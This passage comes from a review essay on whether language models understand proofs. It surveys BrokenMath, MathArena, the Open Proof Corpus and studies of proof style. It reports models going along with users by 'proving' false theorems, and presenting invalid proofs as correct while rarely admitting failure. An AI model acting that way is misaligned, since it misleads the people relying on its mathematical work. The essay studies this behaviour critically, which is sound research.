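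In one small problem of that kind, seven links join the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the points A, B and C. Each numbered point must keep at least one of its links, and each lettered point may keep at most one. This is impossible, because the numbered points need four links between them and the lettered points allow only three. The model is given only nine formulas, such as "1A or 1C" and "if 1A then not 2A", and has to derive a contradiction. A short chain of small steps is enough here, but in larger cases such chains can become extremely long, and a prover who doesn't notice that the formulas are about counting will probably get lost.

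So the models were good at following local consequences and worse at finding the one idea that makes the problem easy, the part of a proof that Poincaré's readers care about. But a person who saw only the formulas might also miss that idea, and all of these models are older than GPT-6. Familiarity with the style of argument could also explain the models' successes. NDL itself was probably new to them, but logic textbooks contain many similar systems.

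Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write invalid proof steps that they reject when shown them in isolation. Like students who make the same mistake, such a model can tell valid steps from invalid ones but doesn't always use that ability while writing.

### Theorems that are false

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested what models do when a user asks them to prove something false. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, had a model turn each one into a plausible falsehood, and had a former olympiad medallist check the results, which left 501 statements. One original problem fixes a positive whole number c and asks for all functions f, from the whole numbers that are at least 10¹⁰⁰ to the whole numbers, such that f(xy + c) = f(x) + f(y). The only solution is the function that is always zero, but the altered version asks for a proof that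 another exists.

GPT-5 did best of the eleven models, but it still claimed to prove 28.5 percent of the false statements. It solved 58.3 percent of the original problems. DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 48.7 percent of the original problems and claimed to prove 70.1 percent of the false statements.

Petrov and colleagues then divided the 318 proof problems by whether a model could solve the original. GPT-5 accepted the false version of 47.2 percent of the theorems it had failed to prove and 20.8 percent of those it had proved. Someone who has just proved that only the zero function works should never agree to prove that another function does too. GPT-5 received the two versions in separate conversations. Another model judged which originals it had solved, so a few of the "solved" problems may have been failures. Even so, a correct proof from GPT-5 was poor evidence that it would notice a false version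 of the theorem.

The simplest explanation is that the model was obeying the user, who asked for a proof. In a further test, Petrov and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the *opposite* of each false statement, and it tried 97.7 percent of the time. They conclude that the prompt determines which side the model argues for. That seems right, but the test measured whether Qwen attempted a disproof, not whether it succeeded, so it doesn't show that Qwen could tell which side was true. Other results fit the obedience explanation better. When the prompt told models to check the statement first, the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.1 offered proofs of false statements fell by 34 points, so in many cases it could find the flaw but didn't check for one unless asked.

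Newer models do much better. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models every month on questions from recent research papers. One of its tests asks a model to try to prove a claim that mathematicians had made or conjectured but that a new paper refutes. The model earns 3 points for calling the claim false, 2 for admitting that it has no proof or has changed the claim, 1 for changing the claim without saying so, and 0 for a supposed proof. A program that always admitted having no proof would therefore score 66.7 percent.

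When the test began in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved the false statements. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses in August did so. In 77 responses Astra said the statement was false, and in the other 91 it said it could not prove the statement.

The table compares five models on this test and on two others. In one, the model has to find the answer to a research question. In the other, it has to write a Lean proof of a research result.

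| Model | Research answers (October) | False claims (October) | Lean proofs (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% | 35.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% | 39.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 38.3% | 49.7% | not tested |

Gemini 4 Argon finds slightly more answers than Opus 5.5 but does about half as well on false claims. It would have done better on those by always giving up. These models' abilities vary much more independently than those of the undergraduates Hodds and colleagues tested. An ability theorist can say that Gemini has some of the abilities and lacks others, but an examiner can't infer from a model's good answers that it would object to a false theorem.

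Training may also explain the improvement since 2025. Developers can train a model to admit defeat when it is unsure, which requires no insight into the theorem. Saying "I can't prove this" is honest and useful, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than saying "this is false", so Astra's 77 rejections count for more than its 91 admissions. The wording of the request may also have helped, since it is easier to refuse when asked only to *try* to prove something.

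### Proofs with mistakes in them

Another way to test whether a model follows a proof is to give it one that might be wrong. This requires proofs that people have graded carefully, and the largest collection is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it, graded 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 competition problems, and marked 43 percent as correct.

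The models often gave a right answer with an invalid proof. On one set of problems, counting only answers with a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent. Only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions included a statement that the model had failed, and 109 of those were o3's.

The corpus also shows how well models grade. On 292 of the proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human grade 89.3 percent of the time. Human judges who graded the same proof agreed with each other 90.4 percent of the time. If two judges err independently, each with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

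(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p ≈ 0.05. By the same reasoning, a grader who is right with probability a agrees with a human grade with probability 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a). Setting this equal to 0.893 gives a ≈ 0.94 for GPT-5, against 0.95 for a human judge. On competition proofs, GPT-5 was therefore about as good a grader as a former olympiad contestant.

Only 36 percent of those 292 proofs were correct, so a program that failed every proof would have scored 64 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4 percent. GPT-5 scored 89 percent at grading and solved 58 percent of the problems in *BrokenMath*, but this doesn't show that checking is easier for it than proving. The two tests used different problems, and giving the same answer every time would score 64 percent at grading but far less at solving competition problems.

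Models were worse at grading their own proofs. For example, o3 graded 83.1 percent of all the proofs correctly but only 76.9 percent of its own. One would expect this if a model that makes an error when writing a proof tends to make the same error when rereading it.

A model might grade proofs well by recalling the official solution and comparing each proof with it. To test this, Dekoninck and colleagues put the official solution in the prompt. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, from 89.3 to 89.0 percent, and no other model's changed significantly. They infer that having seen the solutions in training helps little in finding mistakes. That is plausible, though the result would look the same if the models had already memorised the solutions. A grader could also learn what models' mistakes typically look like. A small open model improved from 70.7 to 83.8 percent after training on other graded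 proofs from the corpus, and some of that gain may have come from recognising typical mistakes without following the arguments.

Planting a mistake in an otherwise good proof avoids this problem, because the surrounding proof doesn't reveal the mistake. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a proof can be valid from line to line and still depend on one false claim, with no visible sign of it. For example, a proof might assume that every norm greater than 1 is a product of primes that are themselves norms. This is false, because 9 is the norm of 3, and the only prime factor of 9 is 3, which is not a norm. But the claim sounds reasonable, and the steps that follow it could be valid for pages.

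*MathCoPilot* (2026) tested planted mistakes on a very small scale by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 polished but flawed proofs of two theorems about partial differential equations. Both models rejected both proofs. When the same models had to write Lean proofs in this area, they managed only by assuming much of the theory. *MathCoPilot* takes this to suggest that criticizing a proof can be easier than constructing one. That may be true, but there were only four verdicts, and a model that rejected every proof would have done just as well.

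It is therefore better to ask where a proof goes wrong as well as whether it is valid. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives a model credit for calling a proof invalid and separate credit for identifying the first wrong step. The instructions also matter, because a grader that knows the theorem well may, like human experts, supply a missing step without noticing that the author left it out. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs the model to act as a strict grader who knows little mathematics and never fills in gaps.

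A model that grades proofs well shows some of the abilities on Avigad's list, especially answering a sceptic. But Poincaré and Bourbaki held that someone can verify every step of a proof without understanding it, and Lean verifies proofs better than any model does. A model that finds the false step has shown that it follows the argument, but it may still not know what the argument is for.

### Problems nobody had solved

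A model that proves an open conjecture can't be recalling an existing proof of it. MathArena's monthly questions come close to this standard. In August 2026, 25 of the 57 research questions came from papers that had just settled an open problem, and the models had no internet access. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.5 percent of the August questions, but these ask only for a final answer, which a model can sometimes guess. A Lean proof can't be guessed in that way. When models had to prove research results in Lean, the best one, Opus 5.5, proved 47.2 percent.

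A model may solve a new problem with familiar methods. In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) argues that current models mostly recombine known building blocks and search among the combinations. Gangloff points out that many of the best-known results from AI systems are examples of something already defined, such as a better construction or a counterexample. By contrast, Évariste Galois introduced a new kind of object to determine which equations can be solved by radicals. He attached a group of permutations to each equation and showed that the group's structure determines whether the equation can be solved this way.

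Gangloff says this picture of models is a conjecture based on a pattern in their results. The Riemann hypothesis fits the pattern badly, since it concerns infinitely many zeros and no single example could prove it. Gangloff could reply that a proof of a general statement may still be a combination of known methods. To settle that, people would have to understand the proof well enough to say which of its ideas are new.

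Even if Gangloff is right, the limit would be on what models can invent, and most mathematicians spend most of their time applying other people's ideas to new cases. On the ability view, then, success on new problems is strong evidence of understanding, whether or not the model works by recombination. Such success is also evidence against the expectation that a system trained on text must eventually show that it doesn't understand, although Bender and Koller can say that post-training gave these models more than text. It would not change Searle's position, since his argument never depended on the problems being old.

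### How good the explanations are

All of these experiments measure whether a model can write or judge a correct proof. Much less work has gone into whether its explanations are any good. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compare models' correct solutions to 382 competition problems on five measures:

- conciseness, which is how much a strong model can shorten the proof without changing the argument;
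- computational ease, which is how far the proof avoids long calculations;
- cognitive simplicity, which is how easy the argument is to follow;
- diversity, which is how many different approaches a model takes when it solves the same problem four times;
- adaptivity, which is whether the model can solve the problem by a method that the user requests.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proofs were the most concise and had the least calculation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on average 3.5 times as long as they needed to be. GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested method. Most of the measures were only weakly related to how many problems a model solved, so a model's correctness score does little to predict how its proofs read.

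Adaptivity is the most useful measure for an examiner. If a model can prove the two-squares theorem by expanding brackets, and then again with Gaussian integers when asked, its success is harder to explain as recall of one memorised text. The other measures are less closely tied to understanding. The expansion proof is short and uses only school algebra, so it would probably score well on conciseness and simplicity, but of the two proofs it is the one that leaves readers wondering why the theorem is true. Petrov and colleagues call their measures proxies and don't claim that scoring well on all of them makes an explanation good. Language models also did most of the scoring, so a model could do well by matching other models' preferences.

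No published study seems to have given models a proof comprehension test like the one Mejia-Ramos and colleagues designed for students, or to have had mathematicians systematically rate current models' explanations of proofs. In the closest published work, an older study, Collins and colleagues found that people tended to rate a model's mathematical answers as more helpful when they were more correct, but that helpfulness and correctness could differ a lot. The gap is surprising because a comprehension test would need no new mathematics, only a few good questions about proofs that students already study, and students' scores for comparison.

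MathArena's developers once judged models' writing themselves. They gave four AI agents 48 hours and 500 dollars each to write a post for the platform's blog, and three people reviewed each post. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote technically strong posts, but these were long, focused on a single problem and were hard for a general reader to follow. Only Claude Opus's post was both relevant and insightful, and it still needed editing. Four posts are weak evidence, but they suggest that solving a problem and explaining it are different skills in models, as they are in people.

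### Euclid's theorems, proved again

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* in order, citing only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. They compared the citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. For each proposition, they divided the number of items both proofs cite by the number at least one cites, which gives 1 if the two lists are the same and 0 if they share nothing. This score averaged about 0.68 between runs of the same model and about 0.37 between a model and Heath's text.

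Euclid's proofs are surely in the training text, so if the models had reproduced them, their citations should have matched his. Claude Opus 4.6 cited exactly what Heath's translation does for under 5 percent of propositions, and used a different argument for about 27 percent. GPT-6 Astra used a different argument for 35 percent, and neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 made any errors. These differences are decent evidence against word-for-word recall of Euclid, though not against recall of the many later proofs of the same theorems.

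The claim that AI has a style of its own has weaker support. The figure of 0.68 comes from three runs of the same model, Opus 4.6, which we would expect to resemble each other. Li and colleagues report that different models also resemble each other more than they resemble Heath. But there is only one human text, so we don't know how similar two human authors would have been.

Much of the difference from Heath may also arise because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Heath's text often leaves definitions and axioms unmentioned. Heath has about four citations per proposition and Opus nearly eight. Even if Opus had cited everything that Heath does, the similarity would have been only about 0.5. Li and colleagues also classified about two thirds of Opus's proofs as following Euclid's route in finer or coarser detail, which supports this explanation.

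Some of the difference is probably real. About 40 percent of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, against 13 percent of Heath's, and when the models cited theorems, they tended to pick earlier ones. Li and colleagues call this "building from the ground up". Such a proof may be easy to check, because each step relies on something basic. But a reader who already knows the later theorems would rather see one cited than proved again, and the plan is harder to see in the longer version.
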